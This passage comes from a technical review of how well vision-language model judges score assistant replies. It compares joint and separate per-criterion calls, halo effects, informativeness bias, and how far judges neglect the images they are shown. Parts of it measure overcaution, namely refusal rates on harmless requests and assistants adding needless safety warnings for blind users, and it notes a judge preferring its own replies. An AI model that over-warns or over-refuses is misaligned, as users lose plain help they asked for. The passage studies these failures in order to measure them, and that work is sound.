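| o4-mini | 80.9 → 75.6 | 53.2 → 45.2 | 65.8 → 55.9 | 83.5 → 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1 → 71.0 | 41.3 → 35.7 | 52.3 → 40.2 | 75.9 → 56.9 |

GPT-4o did worse on every measure in the joint call. It chose the same reply on every criterion in 126 of the 206 open-ended requests with a conflict, up from 70 with separate calls. GPT-5's mean accuracy rose by about 2 points on both open-ended and reasoning tasks. o4-mini lost 5.2 points on reasoning tasks and barely changed on open-ended ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 2.1 points on reasoning tasks but gained 3.4 on open-ended ones. Averaged over the four judges, mean accuracy barely changed on open-ended tasks and fell by 3.0 points on reasoning tasks.

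Trade-off sensitivity fell in seven of the eight rows, including two where mean accuracy rose. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to an order effect, which fits the pattern well.

On open-ended tasks, o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy (the share of requests with every criterion right) rose by 4 points, although it was slightly less accurate on individual criteria and noticed fewer trade-offs. Its mistakes were probably concentrated in fewer requests. A judge that favours the same reply on every criterion gets them all right whenever people also prefer that reply on every criterion. This can happen on the 93 open-ended requests without a conflict between criteria, but on only 17 of the reasoning requests, where o4-mini's pluralistic accuracy fell by 8 points. Higher pluralistic accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a judge is distinguishing the criteria better.

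For o4-mini, repeating the separate calls and taking a majority vote on each criterion raised this share more dependably. The share reached 37.1% on open-ended tasks, about the same as with the single joint call, and 57.9% on reasoning tasks, compared with 45.2% for the joint call. GPT-4o improved similarly, but results for other judges were inconsistent.

### How two opposed verdicts became one

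One of the o4-mini cases shows how the collapse can happen. A user asks for the hair colour, hairstyle and a single ten-year age bracket of a man in a photo. Response 1 puts him in his 30s and describes his hair, but adds remarks about "period attire" and the early 20th century. Response 2 also describes his hair, but puts him in his late 30s to early 40s. Human annotators preferred Response 1 on completeness, because it kept to one decade, and Response 2 on freedom from hallucination.

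With separate calls, o4-mini agreed with them on both completeness and hallucination. In the completeness call, it criticized Response 2 for spanning two decades. In the hallucination call, it criticized Response 1 for inventing the period clothing, which o4-mini could not find in the image.

In the joint call, o4-mini again preferred Response 1 on completeness, but this time its justification cited the remark about period attire as a useful contextual cue. In the hallucination passage that followed, it didn't criticize that remark. It repeated its complaint about the age range, which is a failure to follow instructions rather than a false claim about the image, and again preferred Response 1.

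The judge had already praised the detail, so calling it an invention would have contradicted that praise. But the researchers chose this case to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. A written justification also can't prove what caused a verdict.

### How far the image results go

The limits of pairwise scoring apply here too. The joint call may have strengthened GPT-4o's preference for whichever reply comes first, instead of increasing the halo effect. We also can't convert a 27-point fall in trade-off sensitivity into an expected error on the kitchen rubric.

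The comparison also has no confidence intervals. An accuracy near 78% on 425 independent judgments has a standard error of about 2 points, and several judgments of the same pair of replies aren't fully independent. GPT-5's gain of 2.2 points on reasoning tasks could easily be chance, but GPT-4o's change involves 56 of 206 requests, which is too many to be chance.

With only four judges, the safest conclusion is that the effect depends on the judge. GPT-5's better results don't show that the problem disappears as models improve, because Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also strong models at the time and both did worse on reasoning tasks. The four judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models have since replaced them.

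### Does it help if the judge thinks first?

GPT-4o is the only one of the four models that doesn't use hidden reasoning before it replies. Such reasoning could help in a joint call, because the judge can consider every criterion before giving its first verdict. Xiong and colleagues didn't compare joint calls with and without hidden reasoning, but they did test it with one criterion at a time.

They used two families of open models. InternVL3.5 has a thinking mode that the prompt can turn off, so the same trained model can run with or without thinking. Qwen3-VL comes in two versions, and the Thinking version has had extra training, so any difference between them could come from that training as well as from the thinking itself. The percentage before each arrow is the result without thinking, and the percentage after it is the result with thinking.

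| Judge | Open-ended: mean accuracy | Open-ended: trade-offs noticed | Reasoning: mean accuracy | Reasoning: trade-offs noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 → 61.0 | 44.7 → 62.1 | 62.0 → 65.9 | 54.1 → 69.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 → 60.6 | 34.5 → 66.5 | 56.9 → 70.7 | 35.8 → 83.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 → 65.1 | 61.7 → 64.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 | 75.2 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 → 64.9 | 68.9 → 68.0 | 71.4 → 73.9 | 70.6 → 80.7 |

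Thinking helped both small judges on every measure. It did little for the larger InternVL model, and it helped the larger Qwen model only on reasoning tasks. Turning thinking on looks worthwhile for a team with a small open judge, however the team groups the dimensions.

InternVL3.5-8B's open-ended accuracy rose by only 2 points, while the share of trade-offs it detected rose by 17, so accuracy alone would have made the improvement look minor.

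Without thinking, Qwen3-VL-8B detected only 34.5% of open-ended trade-offs even with separate calls, fewer than GPT-4o detected in a joint call. Xiong and colleagues tested three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained by reinforcement learning on narrow sets of problems, such as maths and charts. These versions were less sensitive to trade-offs on the reasoning tasks than the original model.

### A larger comparison with text

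In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch ran a much larger comparison, using text without images. Their material comes from seven public benchmarks with human labels, which they arranged into nine panels:

- students' answers to chemistry questions (RiceChem)
- chatbot replies to health questions (HealthBench)
- essays by learners of English (ELLIPSE)
- single turns from conversations, and whole conversations (two panels from FED)
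- replies by AI assistants (HelpSteer2)
- long answers to questions from an internet forum (LFQA)
- replies in two kinds of dialogue (two panels from USR)

Three inexpensive judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each judged the same 5,003 combinations of a text and a criterion in both joint and separate calls. The two kinds of call used the same criterion wording, order of answer options and temperature, and both asked for an explanation with each verdict. On most panels, the judges placed each text on a scale, as in the kitchen rubric, rather than choosing between two texts.

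Three judges on nine panels give 27 differences in accuracy. For each difference, Rao and Callison-Burch resampled the texts 10,000 times to estimate how much it would vary with another sample. They call two results separated if the 95% interval of the difference excludes zero, at parity if the 90% interval lies entirely within 5 points of zero, and inconclusive if neither condition holds.

Of the 27 differences, 4 were separated, 16 were at parity and 7 were inconclusive. The signs were nearly balanced, with 13 differences favouring joint calls, 11 favouring separate calls and 3 exactly zero.

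Two of the separated differences are gains for the joint call on the learner essays, 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. The others are losses, 5.3 points for Luna on the long forum answers and 4.5 for Gemini on the assistant replies. Even if the grouping made no difference, one or two of the 27 comparisons would come out as separated by chance. After a correction for this, only the two essay gains remained significant in the main test. In an alternative test that counts how many texts each arrangement did better on, Luna's loss also remained significant. Gemini's loss did not remain significant in either test, which matters because the assistant replies are the closest material to the kitchen example.

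The essays also dominate the overall averages, since they supply almost a third of the verdicts.

| Judge | Joint minus separate, all nine panels | Without the essays |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 points (+0.4 to +2.6) | −0.5 (−1.9 to +0.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 (+0.5 to +2.3) | −0.7 (−1.6 to +0.3) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 (−0.7 to +1.4) | +1.2 (−0.1 to +2.5) |

With the essays included, joint calls look slightly better for two judges. Without them, every interval for the difference includes zero, and the largest plausible loss from joint calls is about 2 points. For judges like these, average accuracy gives little reason to use separate calls.

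### Why the essay scores improved

The joint call may have raised Luna's and Gemini's accuracy on the essays mostly by making them less severe, rather than by helping them read the essays better. All three judges scored the essays far too low. With separate calls, Luna matched the human score only 14.1% of the time and was on average 1.28 levels below it, compared with 1.05 levels in the joint call. Gemini's gap also shrank, from 0.77 to 0.67, while DeepSeek's grew slightly and its accuracy fell by 1.5 points. When most scores are a level or more too low, a small reduction in severity can raise exact accuracy, and a team could get the same benefit by adjusting the scores afterwards.

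Luna's gains were also uneven across the qualities it scored. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% on syntax, from 12.0% to 26.0% on vocabulary, and from 7.8% to 19.4% on phraseology, but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% on cohesion. The joint call may have pulled the scores for different qualities towards a common level. That would raise accuracy on the qualities Luna had scored too harshly and lower it on cohesion, which it had scored most accurately. If so, halo raised the average here, but the accuracy figures alone aren't enough to confirm it.

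Exact accuracy can miss other changes too. On one of the dialogue panels, DeepSeek's accuracy was only 0.3 points lower in the joint call, but its weighted kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.51 because its scores were closer to the human scores, even though they didn't match them more often.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Rao and Callison-Burch made the joint calls eight days after the separate ones, using model names that don't fix a version, so an unannounced update could account for part of any difference. The mix of companies hosting DeepSeek's model had also changed by then. These judges also change some of their verdicts when a request is repeated, which would make a real difference harder to detect, especially on the smaller panels, one of which has only 25 conversations.

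The text results don't contradict the image results. Xiong and colleagues selected pairs of replies for their conflicts and asked judges to choose between them, while most of the text panels are ordinary samples that the judges scored one text at a time. The text judges are also different models, about a year newer. Any of these differences could explain why GPT-4o lost so much accuracy and the three text judges lost so little. Neither study tested a joint call on ordinary photos with 1-to-5 scores and a current judge.

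### Comparisons that answer a different question

Several other studies that seem relevant to the choice between joint and separate calls do not include a joint call. Where separate calls beat a holistic score, the reason may be clearer definitions or better weights, which a joint call could also use.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organization RAND, tested five ways of grading text with a model:

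1. A single rubric, which asks for one overall score in one call.
2. Metaprompting, in which a model first rewrites the rubric to make it more detailed.
3. A list of items, with a separate yes-or-no call for each item and a total at the end.
4. Criteria decomposition, in which a model breaks the rubric into subcriteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights.
5. Automatic prompt optimization, which searches for the wording with the smallest error on artificial examples.

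The single rubric did best overall, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. This isn't evidence for joint calls, because the single rubric returns a holistic score and none of the five methods is a joint call.

The list of items comes closest to separate calls. Its results on 48 biology answers, some with up to 22 items to check, depended on the judge. The figures below are mean absolute errors, rescaled to be comparable across benchmarks, and lower values are better.

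| Judge | Single rubric | List of items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |

The three smaller judges did better with the list, and the two larger ones with the single rubric. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria at once. That would be a reason to try separate calls first with a small judge, but the evidence is weak. The intervals for the two methods overlap for every judge, and the single rubric had the lower error for all five judges on a second biology benchmark, where they graded AI agents' attempts to order DNA.

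Criteria decomposition did worse than the single rubric on both benchmarks where the researchers tried it. On a set of replies to harmful requests, it raised GPT-4.1's error from 0.098 to 0.235. The researchers suspect that the weights, which they had tuned on artificial examples, didn't carry over to real ones. If so, the way the method combines scores caused the failure, which would also have occurred with joint calls.

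Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) make the argument for separate calls in *Autorubric*, which describes the open-source software behind their larger comparison. The software uses one call per criterion by default, again to avoid halo, but the paper's experiments don't test this choice because no configuration uses a joint call. They vary other settings, such as the order of the answer options, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether several runs vote on the verdict.

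In the *Autorubric* paper's experiments, agreement with the reference labels varied more with the choice of judge model than with these settings. On 80 test conversations with six criteria each, Gemini 3 Flash matched the labels 60.4% of the time, GPT-5.4 nano 51.0%, and Llama 3.1 8B 19.4%. Changing the settings moved any one judge by only a few points. The conversations would also suit the missing comparison between joint and separate calls, because some have built-in conflicts, such as replies that read naturally but are factually wrong.

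Farzi (2025), in *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments*, used an LLM to judge whether a passage answers a search query. The method scores exactness, topicality, coverage and contextual fit from 0 to 3 in four separate calls, and a fifth call turns the four scores into one relevance label. The comparison methods were mostly prompts that ask for a single relevance label, and none scored all four criteria in one call.

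The method came first in a 2024 competition on one measure, the rank correlation between its ranking of search systems and the human ranking. It scored 0.992, and the runner-up scored 0.991. In further tests on the competition data with the same small model, Llama 3 8B, the topicality score alone did as well as all four criteria together (0.994 for each). So scoring four criteria separately added little to the ranking there, although it gives people more to inspect.

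The individual labels were much less reliable than the rankings. Only 39% matched the human label exactly, and most of the large errors were in the lenient direction. Lenient errors do less harm to a ranking than to decisions about individual replies.

| Study | What it compared | Did it test joint calls? |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Joint and separate calls, choosing between two replies to an image | Yes |
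| Rao and Callison-Burch | Joint and separate calls on single texts | Yes |
| Dev and colleagues | One overall score against several more complex methods, on text | No |
| *Autorubric* | Different settings for separate calls, on text | No |
| Farzi | Separate calls with a combining call against one overall label, on text | No |

### Why less halo may not mean more accuracy

Separate calls don't reliably improve accuracy, even though Sunkavalli found that they roughly halved the residual halo in essay scores. Accuracy depends on how often the judge is wrong on each dimension, while halo depends on whether it is wrong on several dimensions at once, so separate calls can reduce halo without making errors less frequent.

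When people prefer reply A on one criterion and reply B on another, a judge that chooses the same reply on both is right on exactly one, while a judge that chooses different replies is either right on both or wrong on both. Here is an invented example with 100 such conflicts, and therefore 200 verdicts.

| | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate calls | 45 | 35 | 20 | 125 of 200 |
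| Joint call | 30 | 65 | 5 | 125 of 200 |

Accuracy is 62.5% in both rows, even though the joint call has a stronger halo effect and resolves a third fewer conflicts. The average is unchanged because the joint call replaces equal numbers of complete successes and complete failures with half-right answers.

Halo can also improve the average. In most collections of replies, good qualities tend to go together, so a judge that is unsure about tone will often be right if it follows its opinion of helpfulness. This helps on replies where the two qualities agree and hurts where they conflict. If a joint call gains g points of accuracy on the first kind of reply and loses l points on the second, and a share c of all replies have a conflict, the overall change is

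(1 − c) · g − c · l

If a joint call gains 5 points of accuracy on replies without a conflict and loses 20 on replies with one, it breaks even when 20% of replies have a conflict. At 10%, the joint call is ahead by 2.5 points. At 69%, the share among the open-ended requests of Xiong and colleagues, it is behind by about 12. The same judge can therefore look better or worse in a joint call depending on which replies a team collects. The four image judges lost more accuracy on the reasoning tasks, where 87% of requests had a conflict, than on the open-ended ones. That fits this account, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

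For an assistant that helps people with low vision, replies that do well on some dimensions and badly on others may matter most. Suppose 50 of 1,000 replies are correct and polite but full of needless warnings. With separate calls, the judge scores over-alerting correctly in 30 of the 50. In a joint call, after praising the answer and the tone, it gets only 10 right. If all its other scores stay the same, the joint call lowers its accuracy on over-alerting by 2 percentage points and its mean accuracy over the three dimensions by 0.7.

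A test that treats differences within 5 points as parity could easily rate joint and separate calls as equivalent, even though the judge would miss 80% of the over-cautious replies instead of 40%. The 16 results at parity in the text comparison can't rule out such a failure, because that comparison counts every verdict equally and doesn't report replies with conflicts separately.

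## Can the judge see whether a warning was needed?

The judge often can't see whether a warning was needed, and sometimes it reads the scene correctly but doesn't use that information. Many vision-language judges change their scores surprisingly little when the image is missing, and many favour more detailed replies. Both tendencies could make a judge too lenient on needless warnings. The studies here all used images or video, but none had a judge score over-alerting alone, so applying their results to the kitchen reply is an inference.

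### One warning, three photos

Suppose the assistant names the right tin and adds, "Be careful, there is a knife to the right of the tins." The judge can score the tone from the words alone, but the score for over-alerting also depends on what the photo shows.

| What the photo shows | Tone | Over-alerting |
|---|---|---|
| A knife lying loose beside the tins | 5 | 1 (no needless warning) |
| A knife stored in its block | 5 | 3 (one prominent needless warning) |
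| No knife | 5 | 3 (one prominent needless warning) |

The judge has to decide whether the hazard is there and whether it matters to this person doing this task. Suppose a blind user reaching for a tin is warned about a knife. If there is no knife, the judge can tell the warning is wrong by looking carefully. If the knife is in its block, the warning is true, and the judge has to work out that a stored knife poses little danger to this user. People may disagree about that, since some blind users will want to know about any blade within reach. The rubric should therefore define which hazards are worth mentioning.

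### Measuring false alarms

Deciding whether to warn is a detection problem with four possible outcomes.

| | Scene warrants a warning | Scene doesn't warrant one |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant warns | Hit | False alarm |
| Assistant doesn't warn | Miss | Correct silence |

Sensitivity is the share of hazardous scenes in which the assistant warns. Specificity is the share of harmless scenes in which it stays silent. Over-alerting lowers specificity, which a test set with only hazardous scenes can't measure. In an invented example, assistant A warns every time, while assistant B checks the photo and makes a few mistakes.

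| Test set | Assistant | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct silences | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hazardous scenes | A | 50 | 0 | none possible | none possible | 100% | unknown |
| | B | 48 | 2 | none possible | none possible | 96% | unknown |
| The same 50, plus 50 harmless versions | A | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| | B | 48 | 2 | 5 | 45 | 96% | 90% |

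With only hazardous scenes, assistant A looks slightly better. Adding the harmless versions shows that its warnings carry no information.

The harmless scenes should match the hazardous ones as closely as possible. If every hazard were in a kitchen and every harmless scene in a living room, a model could do well by warning whenever it recognized a kitchen. Photographing the same shelf twice, once with the knife loose and once with it in its block, removes this shortcut.

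Matched photos can also test the judge. If it scores the same reply with each photo, a difference between the scores can't come from the wording. A judge that ignores the photo will give both the same over-alerting score, apart from random variation, so it can be right on at most one photo in each pair.

Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3.5-8B, on 355 matched pairs of construction images. Each pair showed the same worker and excavator, with the worker near the machine in one image and well clear of it in the other. The models classified each scene as hazardous or safe. Qwen classified 74% of the far scenes as hazardous, and InternVL classified 100% of them as hazardous. If the test had contained only near scenes, InternVL would probably have scored almost perfectly.

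Both models had registered the distance. Zhou trained simple classifiers to predict it from the models' internal activations, and these reached an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. AUROC is the chance of ranking a random near scene above a random far one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models' own hazard scores were also higher for the near scene in 79% and 73% of pairs. Zhou describes the score as

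S = b + Δ · r + ε

Here r is 0 for a far scene and 1 for a near one, b is the average score of far scenes, Δ is the effect of moving the worker closer, and ε is the remaining variation. The model outputs "hazard" when S is above 0. If b is 2 and Δ is 1, far scenes score about 2 and near scenes about 3, so the model ranks them correctly but labels both hazardous. When Zhou removed the worker from the images, Qwen's hazard rate fell to 11%. The false alarms came mainly from the worker and the excavator appearing together.

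A judge could make the same mistake when a reply warns a user about a knife they can't see, and accept the warning wherever the knife is. This is an inference, because Zhou's models assessed scenes and didn't grade replies.

Models don't always err towards alarm, though. *SafetyPairs* (2025) also used matched images, with a written policy on what makes an image unsafe, and the most common error was to call both images safe. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) had models inspect simulated homes for hazards. The models missed many hazards, and their precision (the share of reports that were correct) was higher than their recall (the share of hazards found). The best model's F1 score, which combines the two measures, was about 34.7%, compared with 98.0% for a human inspector. A team therefore needs to measure errors in both directions, rather than assume that its judge accepts too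 many warnings and adjust every score upwards.

### Similar measures with other names

Over-alerting isn't an established benchmark measure. Related work uses terms such as oversensitivity, over-refusal, over-reaction and proactive assistance, and measures somewhat different things.

Oversensitivity usually means refusing harmless requests. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 300 harmless requests with images and found refusal rates of up to 76%. The kitchen assistant would pass this test despite its three warnings, because it answers the question. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) has 10,115 pairs that combine the same question with different images and safety labels. A test of over-alerting needs this kind of matching, but the dataset is about whether a request is safe to answer, and its test of excessive caution also measures refusals.

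Studies of live video measure when an assistant speaks. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), not to be confused with the similarly named home-inspection benchmark, tests whether models detect unsafe household actions. Its best models often warned too early, but an early warning, unlike a needless one, may still be about a real danger. *DIVE* (2026) marks the earliest moment at which a person's mistake is visible and compares the timing of the assistant's intervention with it. Timing no longer matters when a judge reads the kitchen reply, so the judge only has to decide whether the warning was needed.

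In *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026), the assistant must decide about every 8 seconds whether to interrupt. One of the paper's measures is the G-mean, usually defined as the square root of sensitivity times specificity. An assistant that always interrupts has a specificity of zero, so its G-mean is zero. The G-mean would also work for measuring over-alerting if the test set includes harmless scenes. In *APM-Bench* (2026), assistants should intervene only when what they can currently observe makes a response useful and actionable. A rubric for over-alerting could use a similar criterion.

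An assistant that ignores the video can outscore one that watches it, even on a benchmark that includes harmless moments. *Speak When You See It* (Chen, 2026) studies assistants that watch people perform tasks such as cooking. On one benchmark, a timer that raised an alarm 25 seconds into every step had an F1 of 0.373 for detecting mistakes, while the best published model had 0.27. Chen then compared pairs of moments from the same recording at the same elapsed time, where only one moment called for the assistant to speak. A timer cannot tell the two apart, so it scores 0.50. On questions about mistakes, an untrained model scored 0.59, while versions trained on similar pairs scored 0.75 to 0.77.

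Chen also found that two models, Qwen3-VL-2B and the much larger Qwen3.8-Max, raised a false alarm in more than half of the steps that contained no mistake. Every 5 seconds, the assistant had to decide whether to warn, so even a modest error rate per decision added up. If each decision had a 10% chance of a false alarm, eight independent decisions would have a 57% chance of producing at least one. The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that considers many objects in a photo and may warn about any of them.

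### Does the judge use the photo?

Zou and colleagues tested whether judges rely on the image by removing it when they compared two answers. On a general benchmark of 7,756 comparisons, GPT-4o agreed with the human choice 66.5% of the time with the image and 65.5% without it. On a second, harder benchmark, agreement fell from 61.1% to 57.9%. Across six judges and both benchmarks, the image never added more than about 4 percentage points, and on the general benchmark two judges did slightly better without it. Judges can reach respectable accuracy without the image because the wording often reveals the better answer, so these small differences don't prove that judges ignore the images they are given.

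Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, studied scores for single replies, which are closer to the kitchen rubric. They tested 26 judges on 1,804 samples drawn from 29 benchmarks. Each judge scored a reply from 1 to 10, then scored it again after one of nine changes to the input. Five of the changes removed or replaced something the judge needed, so the score should have fallen. The other four, such as a cosmetic change to the image, should have left the score unchanged.

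For the damaging changes, Lee and colleagues measured how far the score fell as a share of the largest possible fall:

BD = mean of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), over replies with y > 1

BD stands for bias-deviation, y is the original score and ŷ is the new one. A fall from 9 to 7 gives a BD of 2/8, or 0.25, and a fall from 9 to 1 gives a BD of 1. The table shows selected results, all with the judge's hidden reasoning turned on. The mean covers all 30 configurations, which count four of the models twice, once with reasoning and once without.

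| Judge | Black image | Image from another sample | No question and a black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 0.177 | 0.529 | 0.412 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| Mean of all configurations | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 |

With a BD of 0.192, GPT-5.1 would typically lower a score of 9 to about 7.5 when it could see nothing. It was otherwise a strong model, so general ability is a poor guide to whether a judge checks the image. Newer models have replaced all of these judges, so a team would have to repeat the test on its own judge.

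One objection is that a judge shown a black image can't give a sensible score and should be allowed to decline. Lee and colleagues gave three judges that option. GPT-5 mini declined in 17.2% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B in 26.1% and LLaVA-Critic-7B in 6.5%. The pattern was much the same in the cases they still scored.

A judge like GPT-5.1 would probably often accept a kettle warning whether the kettle was boiling, cold or missing, though this inference about over-alerting is based on overall quality scores. Gemini 3 Pro did well, but it might still miss that a knife was in its block, because a photo of a completely different scene is much easier to spot. Anyone adapting BD to over-alerting should also reverse the scale first, since removing a real hazard ought to raise the over-alerting score.

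### Plausible detail can win

Zou and colleagues identified a likely reason why judges neglect the image, which they call informativeness bias. An answer is more informative if it goes further beyond a minimal reply, with explanations, facts or context. They had GPT-4o decide which of two answers was more informative from the text alone, and its choices matched human ones in over 90% of the cases they checked. They then calculated

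informativeness bias = accuracy when the better answer is the more informative one − accuracy when it is the less informative one

GPT-4o's accuracy was 85.3% when the more informative answer was better and 26.3% when it was worse, a bias of 59 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figures were 79.9% and 39.3%. Length explains only part of the bias, because GPT-4o's was still 44.6 points after the researchers made the answers almost equally long. The benchmark's overall accuracy hid the bias because the less informative answer was better in only 32% of cases. When the researchers balanced the two kinds of case, the judges' accuracy fell to around 55%.

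Warnings about a knife and a kettle are specific and sound useful. We can infer that a judge with this bias might prefer the kitchen reply to a short, correct one, or give it a high helpfulness score and a low over-alerting score. The warnings may even be harder to reject than the answers in this study, because a warning about a stored knife can be entirely true and need not conflict with the image as a false detail does.

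In their benchmark for blind and low-vision assistance, Zhao and colleagues tested a simpler kind of excess by adding redundant text, 114 to 138 characters on average, to a good reply. Judges compared the two versions in both orders. MiniCPM-V4.5-8B chose the longer reply both times in 80.3% of cases and InternVL3.5-8B in 66.7%, compared with 4.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.9% for GPT-5.4. The stronger judges evidently rarely favor padding that adds nothing new, but needless warnings appear to add something, so this result may not extend to such warnings.

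### Seeing correctly and scoring wrongly

A judge can accept a false warning because it misreads the photo, or because it reads the photo correctly but follows the reply's description. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, separated these two errors. They took correct replies and changed a visual detail, such as a colour, a number or a position, while keeping the reasoning plausible. The judge compared the correct and altered replies, and also answered the visual question directly. When it chose the altered reply, the researchers counted the error as a misreading if its direct answer was also wrong, and as following the text if its direct answer was correct.

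| Judge | Chose the correct reply | Misread the image | Read it correctly but followed the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 69.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 76.6% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| Flex-Judge after training on such errors | 85.7% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

Before the extra training, more than half of each judge's errors came from following the text. That share is approximate, because a judge can answer the direct question correctly by guessing or misread something the question doesn't cover. But Zou and colleagues also found that judges often answered a question correctly themselves and then preferred an answer that contradicted theirs.

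Park and colleagues also found that judges rejected an altered reply more reliably when its reasoning was bad too. This suggests that needless warnings are hardest to catch when they sound sensible. For example, a judge might say that the kettle is off when asked, yet still reward "Careful, the kettle is hot" as good safety advice.

### What the assistive benchmark leaves out

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark, VIABLE, has the users and tasks closest to those in the kitchen example. It tests seven judges on 312,365 judgments, built from 10,595 questions about clips of people walking outdoors, indoor scenes and hands manipulating objects. For most of the judgments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 inserted one or two faults into a good reply, and the judge could name up to two faults from the list of 12. When there was one fault, GPT-5.4 named it 52.6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 45.9%, and the best open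 judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, 24.6%. When there were two, GPT-5.4 named both 20.6% of the time.

Bad test data can explain only a little of this. Two researchers checked 200 replies and found the intended fault in 94.8% of them and an unintended one in 6.8%.

The list of faults has a safety code for risky advice and missing warnings, but no code for needless warnings. The judge could classify a warning about an imaginary knife as an object error or an unjustified inference, and a warning about a stored knife as redundant output. The benchmark therefore can't show how often judges detect needless warnings. Training an assistant on feedback from this list might also make it warn more, because the list penalizes missing warnings directly and needless ones only indirectly.

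GPT-5.4 also preferred its own reply to the reference reply in 94.2% of comparisons, whichever was shown first. Some of its replies may have been better, so bias isn't the only possible explanation. Still, if the same model writes and judges the kitchen reply, whatever led it to include the warnings may also lead it to rate them favorably.

In an earlier study of video, *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) had models score answers about 217 videos from 1 to 5. Video-LLaVA gave scores close to 4 in nearly every category. They compared the judges' scores with those from a debate between text models that had the correct answers but couldn't see the videos. Agreement with the debate, measured by weighted kappa, was close to zero for Video-LLaVA and reached 0.60 for GPT-4o in its best category. Because the reference scores came from models rather than people,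 these figures are only a rough guide to accuracy.

We can infer that a judge with this habit would give nearly every reply a similar over-alerting score, so the scores would contain almost no information about the warnings.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to check the image. Lee and colleagues tested a plain instruction to verify the question, image and reply. They also tested a longer procedure in which the judge inspects each one before combining its findings. The table shows the average over all nine changes, where 1 would be perfect.

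| Judge | Original prompt | Plain instruction | Longer procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.612 | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 0.647 | 0.600 | 0.653 |

These gains are modest, and the plain instruction made LLaVA-Critic worse.

Having the judge write down what the image shows can help more, depending on what it writes. Zou and colleagues compared three versions. A general caption left GPT-4o's accuracy almost unchanged, at 65.8% compared with 66.5% without one, because captions often omit the disputed detail. Having GPT-4o answer the question first gave 65.1%, because it then rejected correct details that its own answer lacked. Their own method, which compares the answers with a corrected version, raised accuracy to 75.8%, but it increased the time per comparison from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds for the model they timed.

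Even with this method, GPT-4o chose correctly in only 45.3% of cases where the less informative answer was better. Sometimes the corrected text still contained an error, and sometimes the text was correct but the judge chose the more informative answer.

The correction method should remove a warning about an imaginary knife, but it would probably keep a true statement about a stored one, so it can miss some over-alerting. This suggests that the judge should record the position and state of each object the reply warns about. If the judge describes the photo before seeing the reply, it may omit the kettle, but if it sees the reply first, the words "hot kettle" may influence its description. A team could first request a general list of hazards, then ask neutral questions about any objects the list leaves out.

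*Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision Language Models* (2026) offers some support for describing the scene first, although its models detect hazards rather than judge replies. They detected hazards better with a written account of the objects and their relationships than with the image alone. Prompting them to write such an account also improved detection from the image.

Zhao and colleagues' evidence-gathering system, which they call a judge agent, works in four stages:

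1. A text-only call checks whether the reply is redundant or cut off.
2. Object detection, depth estimation and tracking supply the visual evidence.
3. The judge checks for the remaining faults on the list, using this evidence.
4. The agent returns the two faults with the highest confidence.

With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share of single faults identified rose from 56.6% to 59.0% on walking clips, from 49.2% to 52.5% on indoor scenes and from 51.8% to 57.7% on object handling. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the full agent's accuracy of 29.8% fell to 25.9% without the tools and to 21.1% without the staged procedure, so organizing the checks mattered at least as much as the extra evidence from the tools. The agent took 64 to 124 seconds per sample, compared with about 13.5 seconds for an ordinary judge.

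The researchers also had models revise replies using the judges' feedback. Two blind or low-vision participants preferred the revisions based on the agent's feedback in 67.5% of 40 comparisons, and those based on ordinary feedback in 17.5%. This is only preliminary evidence, because there were just two participants and they couldn't check the replies against the clips.

If a team adapted this agent, over-alerting would belong in the third stage, because the text-only call can recognize repetition but not a needless warning. The tools would help identify warnings about a knife that isn't there or a kettle that is far away, but object detection and depth estimates may not reveal whether the kettle is hot. These are inferences from how the agent works.

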